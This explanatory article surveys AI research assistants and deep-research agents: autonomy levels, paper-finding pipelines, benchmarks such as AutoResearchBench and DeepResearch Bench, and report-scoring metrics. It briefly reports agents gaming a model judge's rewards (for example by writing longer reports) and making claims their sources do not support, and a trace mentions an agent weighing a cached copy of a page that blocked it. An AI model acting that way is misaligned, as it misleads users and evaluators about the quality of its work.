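# How far AI research assistants and deep-research agents can carry out scientific work

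## Research assistants, deep-research agents and autonomous research

An AI research assistant is a computer program that does part of the work of science, such as finding and reading papers, writing cited reports, analysing data or suggesting what to test next. Almost all current assistants run on a large language model, a neural network trained on a vast body of text, and often images, to produce text in response to a prompt. Some systems carry a project from a question to a finished paper, and their makers tend to call this autonomous research. Strictly speaking, research is autonomous when the system, rather than a person, chooses the question and the method, does the work and judges the result. Most systems called autonomous still leave at least one of these steps to people.

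Machines did some scientific work long before language models. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, goes back to DENDRAL, a Stanford project of the 1960s and 1970s that worked out molecular structures from mass spectra. By 2009, Adam, a robot that King and colleagues built to study yeast genes, had completed the full experimental cycle. It represented rival hypotheses in logic, selected experiments to discriminate between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics and revised the probability of each hypothesis. But it could do this only for one narrow kind of question about yeast. Language models can help with a wider range of work, and the same model can search the literature on glaciers and debug a genomics script.

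### From language model to agent

On its own, a language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot look anything up, so what it writes about the literature comes from patterns learned in training. That training ended on a particular date and left no reliable record of which paper a fact came from. Engineers turn the model into an agent by adding tools, a loop and some form of memory. In the loop described in *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), the model reasons about a goal, chooses an action, observes the outcome and repeats until it has finished the task. The pattern dates from ReAct, a 2022 framework, and *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (2026) treats this closed loop as the basic difference between an agent and a chatbot.

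To search the web, the model writes a command in an agreed format. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, reads the command, runs the search and adds the results to the prompt, and the model then runs again on the longer prompt. *IdeaTaste* (2026), a study of whether language models share researchers' taste in ideas, used a small harness with five actions: the agent can record a plan, search a collection of papers, write a draft, condense its history into notes, or submit a proposal, which ends the run. The agent takes exactly one action per response and has at most 20 responses. The harness doesn't fix how many are for searching and how many for writing.

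Condensing the history into notes is a crude form of memory, but it is necessary because a model can read only so much text at a time and every search result takes up some of that space. Since the notes replace the history, a detail they omit may be lost for the rest of the run. Larger systems also save information between sessions, or split the work among several agents that exchange messages.

A trace in OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) shows an agent carrying out a search whose steps nobody had planned in advance. The task was to find the article that does not mention plasmons among the conference proceedings *Scientific Reports* published in 2012, and to name the nano-compound the article studies. The agent began with a broad search, which returned an irrelevant paper on plasmonic crystals. It then reached a page that seemed to block it, considered looking for a cached copy,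 and switched to searching for exact phrases. This search found four candidate proceedings. Some were about plasmonics, so the agent traced them to a 2012 meeting of the European Materials Research Society and looked for the rest of the meeting's papers.

Most of these agents use a simpler technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model source text before it answers. A program first cuts a collection of documents into chunks of about a paragraph each. When a question comes in, a search engine ranks the chunks by how well they match its wording or meaning. The program then copies the best few into the prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them. As in an open-book exam, the model can use material it hasn't learned, such as a paper published last week, and the reader has a passage to check. But if the search misses the right paragraph,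 the model may still answer, using the wrong paragraph or its training. RAG also doesn't guarantee that a sentence agrees with the chunk it cites.

Plain RAG searches once, while an agent searches repeatedly, basing each new query on what it has just read. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) uses this difference to separate deep-research agents from single-pass retrieval.

### Three kinds of assistant

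A literature-retrieval agent finds papers that match some need, such as every trial of a drug in children, and leaves the reading to the user. A deep-research agent works through many sources over minutes or hours and writes a report with citations. A multimodal assistant takes in images, tables, plots or video as well as text. LabOS, from groups at Stanford and Princeton, is an ambitious multimodal assistant. Zhang Jiaxin (2026) reports in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily* (*AI参与科研方式发生深刻变化*) that LabOS links several agents to a pair of smart glasses, follows what a scientist does at the bench and raises an alert when the experiment departs from expectations, while the scientist stays in control.

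Actual products mix these. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the company's report-writing agent also reads images and PDFs and analyses data by writing and running Python code. The distinction is still useful because the form of the output determines how a user can check it. A user can check a list of papers for recall (the share of the relevant papers that the agent found) and precision (the share of the found papers that are relevant), but must check a report claim by claim and a plot by looking at it.

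### What counts as deep research

Deep research became a product category before anyone had defined the task. *Characterizing Deep Research* (Java, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal definition, based on how an ideal human expert who does not already know the answer would handle a query using a fixed collection of documents. The query calls for deep research if it is high in both search intensity and reasoning intensity. Search intensity is high if the expert would have to process many "information units", each roughly a paragraph. Reasoning intensity is high if finding, processing or combining those units takes non-trivial reasoning. The rough thresholds are 20 units, reached through at least 10 searches, and more than ten minutes of the expert's time.

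A question must meet both the search and reasoning conditions to count as deep research. "Properties of the material used in this paper" fails on search because one document holds the answer. "List of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2024", a machine-learning conference, fails on reasoning because the list, though long, only has to be copied. Finding a material from a description of its measured properties meets both conditions, because each failed search has to inform the next one. So does listing every Oscar-winning film that runs 80 to 95 minutes and is based on a book by a woman. Whether a question qualifies also depends on what documents exist, so the film question would no longer count if someone published a web page with that exact list.

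For Java and colleagues the long report is secondary. They represent the answer as a list of claims, each with sub-claims that support it (the material, say, and the paper that reports it), and they score the list. For an answer with n claims A₁ … Aₙ,

precision = (1/n) × Σ s(Aᵢ) · p(Aᵢ)

where s(Aᵢ) is 1 if the claim is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(Aᵢ) is the share of its sub-claims that are right. Recall follows the same scheme but divides by the number of claims in the true answer. Suppose five materials fit a description. An agent names four, three of them correctly, but for one of those three it cites a paper that does not exist. Two claims survive, so precision is 2/4 and recall 2/5. The correct material with the invented source earns nothing, which is harsh but sensible: the agent may simply have remembered or guessed it, and a user has no way to confirm it. A stricter version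 of the score takes the minimum over the claims instead of the average, so a single wrong claim brings precision to zero.

Definitions of deep research vary. *From Simple QA to Deep Research* (2026) separates "deep search", which looks for one hard-to-find fact, from deep research proper, which can have several good answers and requires building an argument from the evidence. Java and colleagues count both as deep research. The survey *Deep Research* (2025) uses the term more broadly still, for a progression from agents that look up answers to full "AI scientists", while *Deep Research of Deep Research* (2026) argues that most surveys define it too narrowly, as search plus report writing. These differences matter when reading benchmark scores, because an agent can be very good at finding a single obscure fact and still write a poor survey, and both results may be reported as deep research.

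### From literature tools to workbenches

The tools of 2022 to 2024 mostly worked with papers. Elicit, PaperQA2 and OpenScholar searched scientific literature and answered questions from it with references. Google launched a deep-research product in late 2024, and OpenAI followed on 2 February 2025 with the agent that popularised the name "deep research". OpenAI had trained it on hard browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. A run took 5 to 30 minutes, and OpenAI reported that the agent did better on expert-level tasks the more it browsed. Perplexity and xAI soon released their own versions, and open-source copies appeared, with Hugging Face's among the first.

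By 2026, AI companies were selling complete working environments for scientists. In April, OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for research and drug discovery (Poltorak, 2026, *Researchers say Anthropic's release of Claude Science will help speed up drug discovery*). Anthropic released Claude Science on 30 June. *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a coordinating agent with more than 60 ready-made skills and connectors for fields such as genomics and structural biology, and a reviewer agent that checks citations and calculations. The software provides the code that produced each figure and asks before using new computing resources. Unlike the deep-research agents of 2025, which produced reports, a workbench can also run the analysis that a report calls for.

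### Who decides at each stage

A research project has roughly eight stages, whether people or AI do it: choosing a question, reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, choosing a method that could show the hypothesis to be wrong, carrying out the work (such as running code or growing cells), analyzing the data, judging whether the result is sound and whether it matters, and communicating it. Real projects constantly return to earlier stages. *AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey, groups the work into five stages that begin with the literature, so choosing a question has no stage of its own. That omission is unfortunate because people have mostly kept this choice for themselves, though this is changing. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) found that scientists often ask ChatGPT what to investigate while they explore a field, but usually bring their own idea once they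 are developing a specific question.

*Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review by Guo, Di and colleagues (4 December 2026), uses a grid of research stages and levels of autonomy, which run from assistants for single tasks to "machine scientists". The grid can show that a system has high autonomy at one stage and low autonomy at another. For example, an agent may run a thousand simulations unsupervised but have had no say in their purpose, so autonomy should be judged at every stage by who makes the decisions. *From Automation to Autonomy*, by Zheng, Deng and colleagues, uses only three levels, Tool, Analyst and Scientist. King's six levels are the most practical to apply because King specifies what is left to people at each one.

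| Level | What the system does | What people decide |
|---|---|---|
| 0: none | Runs the searches or calculations that someone requests | Question, hypotheses, experiments, conclusions |
| 1: task | Does one bounded task, such as retrieving papers or analysing data | The task, its inputs and the meaning of the result |
| 2: workflow | Links several tasks and may propose hypotheses or experiments | Which proposals to pursue, with repeated intervention |
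| 3: closed loop | Selects and runs experiments, analyses them and updates its model within a fixed question | The objective, the available actions and the limits |
| 4: research programme | Forms sub-questions and hypotheses, tests them and reports within a broad domain | High-level goals, resources, ethical limits, review points |
| 5: open-ended | Identifies important problems and invents concepts and methods | Nothing within the process of discovery |

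Autonomy is separate from ability. King points out that a Level 3 system may make an important discovery while a Level 5 system produces trivial or mistaken work. Adam, which fits the description of Level 3, ran more than a decade before the first deep-research agent, which drew on far more knowledge but ran no experiments.

A level also describes how a system is meant to work, which can differ from how it works in an actual run. Zhang reports that a Stanford geneticist gave Kosmos, a data-analysis system, a dataset of 30 million rows, and that it at first ignored a column distinguishing two kinds of DNA region. It found an unnoticed feature of cancer cells only after scientists corrected it. A correction, hint or decision of this sort is an intervention, and an agent's unaided success rate is the share of tasks it completes correctly without any interventions.

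The scales disagree most about systems near the top. Pfister (2026), in *ScientistTwo*, presents a "fully autonomous" system that takes a problem from a human expert, then forms hypotheses, runs computational experiments and writes the paper without intervention. It could reach at most Level 4 on King's scale, because a person sets the problem. *AutoResearch AI*, a May 2026 survey, uses a scale from L0 to L4 based on who has the authority to accept a result. This test is stricter, and more useful for deciding whether to believe a result. A pipeline can run unattended and remain at L2, "human-verified, AI-executed", as long as researchers must check its papers before relying on them. The survey places The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that wrote machine-learning papers by itself, at L2. ScientistTwo's favourable reviews came from automated reviewers, so the same doubt applies to its papers.

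A single project can show how the levels differ. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Aspuru-Guzik, 2026) describes a search for the best oxidant for making an organic dye. The reaction mixtures sit in small wells, and an instrument separates each mixture and identifies its molecules by mass. At Level 1, a chemist would choose the oxidants, decide which wells to measure, run the instrument and use the model only to identify which peak in the spectra is the dye.

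The campaign as it ran comes close to Level 3. People set its limits, and software had to authorise and validate any operation that changed the state of the equipment. Within those limits, the agent submitted measurement jobs, interpreted the spectra, flagged failed experiments and ranked the oxidants. Its ranking matched the one from a conventional script, and organic chemists confirmed its readings. The evidence on how well the agent chooses which wells to measure comes from a simulation that replayed the stored data. It reached the highest-yielding condition at about its seventh measurement, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. That is a useful saving, but a replay doesn't test how the agent handles physical problems such as spoiled samples or clogged needles.

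At Level 4 the agent would receive little more than the name of the dye and a budget. It would have to work out whether to vary the oxidant at all, add candidates that nobody had listed, find out why some reactions failed and write up the result. Chemists would check in at agreed points. Each wrong turn would use up reagents and days at the bench. In mathematics, by contrast, Zitnik (2026) observes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that a program can often check a candidate solution as soon as it appears, at negligible cost, so a system can be wrong thousands of times before it finds a right answer. In biomedicine each test is slow and costly and answers only part of the question.

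## Finding the relevant papers

A user can open any paper on a list and see whether it belongs, but no program can confirm that the list is complete. How much this matters depends on what the user wants. Someone looking for one half-remembered paper knows at once whether the agent has found it. A newcomer to a field wants a sample that covers the main lines of work, so twenty good papers can be enough, and a missing paper matters little if the list has a similar one. A systematic review has to include every study that meets its stated criteria, because missing studies could change the pooled result.

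### How a retrieval agent searches

Asta Paper Finder, from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a convenient example because *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) describes every stage of it. It is a fixed program that calls a language model at set points. Its builders found this design cheaper and more reliable than letting the model direct the whole search.

Suppose a user asks for recent papers that estimate crop yields from satellite images without using weather data. A model first splits the request into its content, any limits on year, author or venue, and preferences such as "recent", which affect the ranking. It then breaks the content into weighted criteria (estimates yields, uses satellite images, uses no weather data). If the user wants one known paper instead, the program searches titles, asks a language model which paper the user means and looks the answer up in the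 database. It also collects sentences that contain the key terms and counts which papers they cite, so it can find a paper by a nickname its authors never used.

The model rephrases the crop question in several ways, and the program sends these versions and the original to a search engine. Search engines match text in two main ways. Keyword search ranks a text by the query words it contains and gives rare words more weight. It works well for the exact name of a gene or dataset, but a query for "heart attack" can miss a paper that only uses "myocardial infarction". Embedding search turns the query and each passage into lists of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings, and returns the passages whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match synonyms but tends to give similar results for "with weather data" and "without weather data".

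An agent that runs several searches has to merge their rankings. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Where Scientific Search Agents Fail*, merged a keyword ranking of titles and abstracts with one of full texts by reciprocal-rank fusion, which scores each paper by adding up 1/(60 + rank) for each list. A paper ranked fifth on both lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, which is higher than the 0.026 for a paper ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other.

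Asta's search engine returns passages, and the program groups them by paper. If a passage mentions another paper's finding, the program also groups it under that paper, so a paper can become a candidate because of what others wrote about it. A model then reads each candidate's title, abstract and passages, rates it on every criterion and assigns an overall grade. *Towards Recursive Self-Evolving Agentic Literature Retrieval* (2026) presents PaSaMaster, an agent that works in much the same way. It writes a checklist of requirements before searching and uses the ranked results to refine its next search.

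Next, Asta takes the papers with the two highest grades and collects the papers they cite and the later papers that cite them. It also has the model write new queries based on the relevant papers whose embeddings are farthest from the query, because those papers are at the edge of what the search has covered. Asta grades every new candidate the same way.

The search stops when it has found enough highly relevant papers, exceeded its limit on graded candidates, or completed a fixed number of rounds. These rules keep the cost down but don't measure how many relevant papers remain, so the end of a run is not evidence that the list is complete.

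Citations are worth following because they record connections that a paper's wording may not show. *SciNet* (2026), a set of 8,940 retrieval tasks about relations between papers, makes this argument against agents that rely on embeddings alone. Sahu, Charlin and Pal (2026) measured the gain in *Rethinking Literature Search Evaluation* by giving their pipeline the text of each of 250 computer science papers from June 2025 and counting how many of the paper's references it found. Recall levelled off near 15% with keyword queries alone, even with 100,000 results, but passed 80% within the first 10,000 results when the pipeline also followed bibliographies.

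However, 10,000 papers are too many to read, so their ranking matters. With the best ranking method, the first 1,000 results contained 51.9% of the references, and the first 20 contained 9.6%. About three of those 20 results were references (a precision of 16.8%). Following citations gets the right papers into the pool, but ranking them near the top is hard.

Asta's fixed procedure compared well with a freer agent. On PaperFindingBench, a set of difficult search requests within AstaBench, Asta scored 39.7% in 2025 on a mix of recall and ranking metrics. GPT-5 in a plain agent loop scored 26.4% and cost 43 cents per request, against 6 cents for Asta, which used the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash. However, Bragg and colleagues built both Asta and the test. They included many requests that Asta had handled badly, which puts it at a disadvantage. But for most requests nobody knows how many relevant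 papers exist. Bragg and colleagues estimate the number by pooling the results of several lenient Asta runs and multiplying by a factor between 2 and 10, so the recall part of the score is rough.

### Recall, precision and overlap

Suppose that 80 relevant papers exist and an agent returns 60, of which 36 are relevant. Recall is 36/80, or 45%, and precision is 36/60, or 60%. Overlap, also known as intersection over union, divides the papers that appear on both lists by the papers that appear on either. Here that is 36/(80 + 60 − 36) = 36/104, about 35%. Another common summary, F1, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall:

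F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.45 / (0.60 + 0.45) = 51%

The same list thus scores 35% or 51% depending on the measure. For a single list, overlap equals F1/(2 − F1), so an overlap of 9% corresponds to an F1 of about 17%, and an F1 of 55% to an overlap of about 38%. The conversion is only approximate for averages over many questions, but it is accurate enough to avoid comparing scores on different scales.

An overlap score also doesn't show whether the agent missed relevant papers or included irrelevant ones. If the agent returned 200 papers and 60 were relevant, recall would rise to 75%, precision would drop to 30%, and overlap would fall to 60/220, or 27%. A systematic reviewer would much prefer this longer list, despite its lower overlap.

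### Looking for one paper among three million

*AutoResearchBench* (Xiong, Luo and colleagues, April 2026) is a large test of both kinds of search. It has 1,000 computer science problems, which agents answer by searching more than three million papers from arXiv, an online archive of preprints. In 600 of the problems, the agent must identify one target paper or recognise that none exists, which is the correct answer for 60 of them. In the other 400, it must find every paper that meets a set of conditions.

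The clues to the target papers are deliberately obscure. In one problem, the clues are that an author of the paper had earlier posted a preprint on predicting sequences of points along elongated structures, that the paper's algorithm compares items using a shape with sides one unit long, and that three principal components account for about a third of the variance. Annotators took such details from the full text, left out main claims and dataset names, and reworded the clues so that keywords would not match. They favoured papers with 10 to 100 citations, which a model is unlikely to remember from training.

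Thirteen models attempted the problems in the same agent loop with the same search tool, and none reached 10% on either task. Besides the three in the table, they were Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max, Seed 2.0 Pro, three sizes of Qwen3.5, DeepSeek V3.2, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. The last column shows the leading models' scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the open web. *AREX* (2026), a paper on training search agents, reports these scores.

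| Model | Target paper found | Overlap with the full set | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.39% | 6.56% | 83.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.93% | 9.31% | 85.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.44% | 8.12% | 82.7% |

Part of the gap arises because the deciding detail in a scientific paper may be in an appendix, a proof or a figure caption, and not in the title, abstract or any web summary. The agent has to open the paper, understand the method and check several technical conditions together. The choice of search tool explains little of the gap. When Xiong and colleagues gave four of the models ordinary web search instead, average accuracy on target papers fell from 5.42% to 3.97%.

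The rest of the gap comes from how the annotators wrote the problems. They removed each paper's topic and main claim, which are usually what a researcher remembers about a half-forgotten paper. Agents do far better when they have those cues. On another part of AstaBench, which asks for the paper behind a specific biomedical question, Asta put the right paper in its first 30 results 90.7% of the time, and GPT-5 in a plain loop did so 82.7% of the time. An AutoResearchBench score of 9% is therefore a fair measure of how well an agent searches by obscure detail, but it doesn't predict well how the agent would do in an ordinary search.

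Complete products also did better than bare models run in a loop. In a random sample of 50 target-paper problems, OpenAI's deep-research agent found the target paper in 11 (22%, with a margin of error from about 13% to 35%). Gemini 3.1 Pro in Google's AI Studio found it in 7, and the research assistant Alphaxiv found it in none.

In September 2026, Li and Zhao reported that a later model, GPT-5.6 Luna, reached 24.6% accuracy with keyword queries on the 540 target-paper problems that have an answer. This isn't directly comparable with the 9.39%, because they left out the problems with no answer and because half of the 7,703 papers in their full-text collection were benchmark targets, which makes the targets easier to find.

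The study is more useful for locating the failures because it recorded whether the target ever appeared in the search results and whether the agent tried to open it. When the agent searched with the whole question, the target appeared for 38.3% of problems. With short keyword queries it appeared for 88.1%, yet accuracy rose only from 17.8% to 24.6%. In 277 of the 407 failures with keyword queries, the target was in the results but the agent never tried to open it. Even when the target first appeared among the top five results, the agent ignored it almost half the time.

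To make the agent read more, Li and Zhao added a rule that forced it to inspect a candidate paper after each search. The agent made 27.4% more inspections, but the extra ones were mostly of the wrong papers. The number of problems in which it inspected the target rose only from 191 to 199, and accuracy did not change. Sixty answers went from wrong to right and sixty from right to wrong, so the result of a single run seems to depend a lot on luck.

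Repeated runs on AutoResearchBench show a similar result. According to the AutoResearchBench Team's project page, Kimi K2.5 finds 6.0% of targets in one run, but 24.2% when a target counts as found if any of 16 runs finds it. Someone still has to pick the right answer out of the 16. A person who would recognise the paper on sight can do that, so rerunning a failed search is worthwhile for them.

### Collecting every paper

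Running the search again helps less when the aim is to find a complete set of papers. Taking the best of 16 runs raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's average overlap from 6.2% to 12.7%, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that the runs keep missing the same papers. The sets are small, averaging about nine papers. In a sample of 100 problems, Gemini scored zero on 31 and never reached an overlap of 40%.

Models also differ in when they stop searching. Claude Opus 4.6 continued for 27 turns on average and included papers that didn't meet the search conditions, while GPT-5.4 stopped after fewer than four turns and missed much of the correct set. GPT-5.4's results overlapped more with that set, but neither model had a good way to determine when its search was complete.

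Java and colleagues tested collection on a wider range of subjects with LiveDRBench, a benchmark of 100 tasks such as finding every paper that uses a given group of datasets or looking for prior work that overlaps with a proposed idea. OpenAI's deep-research agent had the highest overall F1 score, 0.55. Scores on individual categories ranged from 0.02 to 0.72 across systems.

To explain the scores, Java and colleagues worked out the smallest set of queries that would lead to each answer and checked how many of these each agent had covered. OpenAI's agent covered 66.0%, the open-source DeepResearcher 53.4%, Perplexity's agent 52.0% and Gemini's 46.8%. The researchers conclude that breadth of search is the bottleneck, since OpenAI's agent explored the most separate directions and also scored highest. The agents did miss between a third and just over half of the necessary queries, but the results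 give less support to the idea that issuing more queries would fix this. DeepResearcher issued about ten queries per task and covered more of the necessary ones than Gemini's agent did with about sixty.

In *TaxoBench*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) gave seven deep-research agents the topics of 72 highly cited surveys about language models. They compared the papers each agent listed with those the surveys' authors had sorted into categories, about 53 per survey. The best agent, OpenAI's o3, found 20.92% of the surveys' papers (its recall), and 29.29% of the papers it listed were among them (its precision). In a repeat with three newer agents, the highest recall was 25.14%. The newer agents gained recall mainly by listing more papers, which lowered their precision.

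A paper's reference list is an imperfect standard for judging a search, however, and some of the papers counted as wrong may have been relevant. When Sahu and colleagues had a language model rate the references in their 250 papers, it rated only 51% as at least moderately relevant, compared with 86 to 88% of the papers in the best automatic rankings, cut to the same length. Authors were also about 2.5 times as likely as those rankings to select work by themselves or a direct collaborator. The comparison favours the rankings, because the model judged relevance from titles and abstracts alone, as the ranking programs did, and a reference to a statistical method or a piece of software looks irrelevant on that evidence. Still, an agent with 21% recall on TaxoBench may give a newcomer a good sample of the literature. It would miss too much for someone who needs the whole literature, because flaws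 in the reference lists cannot fully explain a miss rate of almost 80%.

Zhang and colleagues then tested organisation separately by giving models the experts' papers to sort. The experts' category trees were 4.86 levels deep on average, and the deepest of 70 model runs was 0.89 levels shallower. Some models also split topics too finely. GPT-5.6 Sol produced about 28 categories per survey, while the experts had 14. Grouping is partly a matter of taste, and the models agreed with the published surveys about which papers belong together more than two human annotators agreed with each other. The annotators did better than the models on the chain of headings above each paper. After a correction for depth, they were still 13 points closer to the experts, mostly because their category names were more like the experts'.

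### Screening for systematic reviews

Reviewers who need every relevant study usually start with a broad database search, which may return thousands of records, and then screen the titles and abstracts by hand. Active-learning software can sort these records. As a reviewer labels some as relevant or irrelevant, the program learns from the labels and moves the likeliest remaining records to the top. The order improves with each label, and the reviewer stops before screening every record. *AI for Auto-Research* lists an effort reduction of up to 95% for ASReview, an open-source tool of this kind from 2021. That figure is a best case and predates screening by large language models, so it provides little evidence of their accuracy.

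A figure for saved effort also means little without the recall at the point where the reviewer stopped. If a search returns 10,000 records and the reviewer reads only the 500 that the program ranks highest, that saves 95% of the reading. But relevant records are rare, so even if the reviewer checks a random 300 of the other 9,500 and finds none, the unread records could still include about 90 relevant ones (at 95% confidence). To rule out more than five, the reviewer would have to read over 3,700 of the 9,500 without finding one, which would use up more than a third of the saving. When a missed trial could change a medical conclusion, it is therefore hard to separate the time that AI screening saves from the risk it adds.

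### Estimating what the agent missed

A user can roughly estimate recall by checking how many papers already known to be relevant appear in the results. In the earlier example, the user has 60 results, finds that 36 are relevant, and does not know that 80 relevant papers exist. Before the search, the user collects 20 relevant papers from other sources, such as an old review and a colleague's recommendations, and withholds them from the agent. If 9 of the 20 appear in the results, estimated recall is 9/20, or 45%. The estimated total is then 36/0.45 = 80, so about 44 relevant papers are missing.

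With only 20 seed papers, the estimate is rough. Nine out of 20 is compatible with a true recall of about 26% to 66%, and so with a total of roughly 55 to 140 papers. Even the highest recall in that range would leave the list far from complete.

Testing whether an agent finds papers the user already knows, called seed papers, usually overestimates its recall, because these papers tend to be famous and well cited, and agents find such papers most easily. It helps to include obscure papers, older ones and ones that use different terminology, and to drop any that don't meet the search criteria. The seed papers that the agent missed are also worth reading. If most of them come from one journal or use one unfamiliar term, the user can search that journal or term next.

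## Producing a cited report

A deep-research agent also reads the papers it finds, chooses what to use and writes a report, which gives it more ways to fail. It can misread a relevant paper, or read it correctly but leave it out.

### From request to finished report

Suppose a user asks what researchers know about microplastics in drinking water. The request is vague, because the user might care about health effects, ways of removing the particles, or whether anyone can count them reliably. Some agents ask a clarifying question or two, while others guess. The agent then writes a plan that divides the topic into sub-questions, such as where the particles come from, how many there are, and what they do in the body.

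*Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a minimal set of three tools for the research itself: one to search, one to fetch a page and one to stop. In larger systems, a coordinating agent gives each sub-question to a separate agent, and these agents work in parallel. This saves time and keeps the pages on health effects from filling up the prompt of the agent that is reading about measurement.

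Each agent condenses what it reads into notes and keeps the source's address with them. Note-taking can account for most of the work. In a test reported in *DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the open-source system Open Deep Research averaged 134 searches and 693 model calls per report, and about 92% of the model's responses were summaries of web pages.

The coordinator compares the notes with the plan and orders more searches where something is missing. A model then outlines the report and drafts it from the notes. It can attach citations as it writes or add them in a separate pass that matches finished sentences to notes. The separate pass is riskier because the model may write a sentence from memory and then look for a source that seems to fit. Some systems finish by checking the draft against the request and revising it.

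A more elaborate workflow can make up for a weaker model. Open Deep Research, running the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash, covered 57.1% of the expected content on 24 questions. The same model covered 45.4% in a simpler framework that made about ten searches. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 16 agents in the main test, covered 58.7%. The workflow may not explain the whole difference, because Open Deep Research searched the live web while the simpler framework searched a copy of Wikipedia, and Open Deep Research's reports were five times as long.

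### How agents learn to search

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded, so developers train search agents largely on questions with one short, known answer. They can generate such questions by starting from one fact, following links to others, and describing the path without naming anything on it.

An agent can reach the right answer through a lucky guess or a poor search, so Yu and colleagues suggest training tool use separately from judgement, and rewarding the agent for covering the evidence and recovering from failed steps. Reports are harder to score because they have no single right answer. One solution is to have a model judge (a language model that scores another system's output) grade each report against a rubric (a list of separate criteria). The agent then learns whatever the judge rewards, even when the judge is wrong. For example, it will learn to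 write long reports if the judge scores them higher.

### Where a run loses information

In the microplastics example, suppose one study counts only particles larger than 100 micrometres and finds 10 per litre, while another counts everything above 1 micrometre and finds 300. If the notes include the two results but not the size limits, the report may wrongly present them as a contradiction, or as a rising trend if the second study is newer, even though both citations point to real papers that contain the numbers.

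Huang and colleagues measured how much is lost between research and writing by scoring the material that seven models retrieved and then scoring their reports in the same way. The reports no longer fully covered 47.0% of the items that the retrieved material had fully covered. Details were lost most often, and even Qwen3.8 Max, which kept the most overall, retained 88.1% of the items directly connected to the topic but only 45.8% of those three links away. Some of this is good editing, since a report has to be selective. But an omission is therefore weak evidence that the agent found nothing on a point, and a follow-up question may recover the missing material.

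Runs also go wrong during the search, in ways that depend on the model. In Yu and colleagues' tests of fact-finding, GPT-5-mini stopped too early in 75 of 100 tasks on one benchmark. MiroThinker-30B, a smaller open model, kept going but wrote poor queries in 47 of 100 tasks on another. About 8% of its steps on that benchmark failed because websites blocked automated readers. Agents often recover from such problems. On a third benchmark, 72% of MiroThinker's steps contained a tool-use error, yet it answered 63% of the questions correctly.

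Yu and colleagues define three types of failure for reports. They had GPT-5 check 100 runs of each of two systems for these failures, and a run could show more than one type.

| Failure | Open Deep Research with GPT-5 | Step Deep Research with Step-3.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores conflicting sources or leans too heavily on one | 10 | 23 |
| Makes claims that the retrieved sources don't support | 25 | 80 |
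| Drifts away from the request | 51 | 7 |
| None of these | 44 | 13 |

Unsupported claims tend to appear when a user asks for something the agent could not find. For example, the model may fill in a requested cost column even though the sources give no costs. Agents drift from the request because, as their notes pile up, the original instructions become a small part of a very long prompt. The counts are rough, partly because GPT-5 was grading a system that runs on GPT-5, but the systems differ enough to suggest that users should learn how their own agent usually fails. Rereading the request next to the report will catch many of the errors if the agent drifts, but catching invented claims requires opening the sources.

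### What the user can decide

Perplexity, an AI search company, built a benchmark from its users' requests and had a language model fill in what those requests left out. *DRACO* (2026) lists the additions: the user's role, the form of the output, the sources to use, the time period, the things to compare and the region. For example, a terse note about three medium-format cameras became a request from a professional photographer switching from a Canon R5 for commercial fashion work in New York. Perplexity found that fuller requests tend to have better outcomes, but this may be because people who can write a detailed request know more about their subject.

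A fuller version of the microplastics question might ask for 1,200 words, written for an engineer at a water utility, on how well treatment plants remove the particles. It might also tell the agent to use peer-reviewed studies since 2020 and to state the smallest particle each study could detect. The last condition makes it harder for the agent to omit these detection limits. Restricting the sources can keep out press releases, but it may also keep out the newest preprints.

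Agents follow length limits only loosely. When Huang and colleagues asked for 1,200 words, GLM 5.2 averaged 1,496 and Gemma 4 31B averaged 1,035. Shortening a report may reduce its coverage proportionally less than its length. When Qwen3.8 Max cut its reports from 2,252 words to 1,198, coverage fell from 49.1% to 43.3%.

Some products show the plan and wait for approval before starting the run. Reading the plan takes a minute, while the run may take half an hour, so users can catch a misunderstanding before spending that time. They can also check the finished report against the approved plan. The benchmarks described below can't measure how much approval helps, because each scores a single report produced from a single request.

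### Scoring a report against another report

Because an open question has no answer key, *DeepResearch Bench*, by Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), evaluates each report by comparing it with another report on the same question. Its 100 tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, cover 22 fields in proportion to the research requests people sent to a chatbot. People with a doctorate or more than five years of experience in the field proposed the tasks.

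The scoring method, called RACE, has four steps. First, a model judge reads the task and decides how much weight to give comprehensiveness, depth, instruction-following and readability. Second, it writes specific criteria under each heading, with weights of their own. Third, it reads the report alongside a reference report and scores both on every criterion. Finally, a program adds up the weighted scores and computes

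score = S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

The RACE score on DeepResearch Bench is a report's points divided by the combined points of that report and a reference report. A report with 6 points against a reference with 8 scores 6/14, or 43%. Two equally good reports score 50% each, so a score just under 50% means the report is almost as good as the reference, not that it earned half marks. *ResearchRubrics* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites the sub-50% scores on DeepResearch Bench as support for its own finding that agents fall well short, but RACE scores can't support that finding.

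The choice of reference reports also matters. Du and colleagues took theirs from Google's Gemini deep-research agent and used a Gemini model as the judge. In the 2025 results, Gemini's agent came first with 48.9%, about what one would expect from a system compared with its own earlier work, and OpenAI's agent scored 47.0%.

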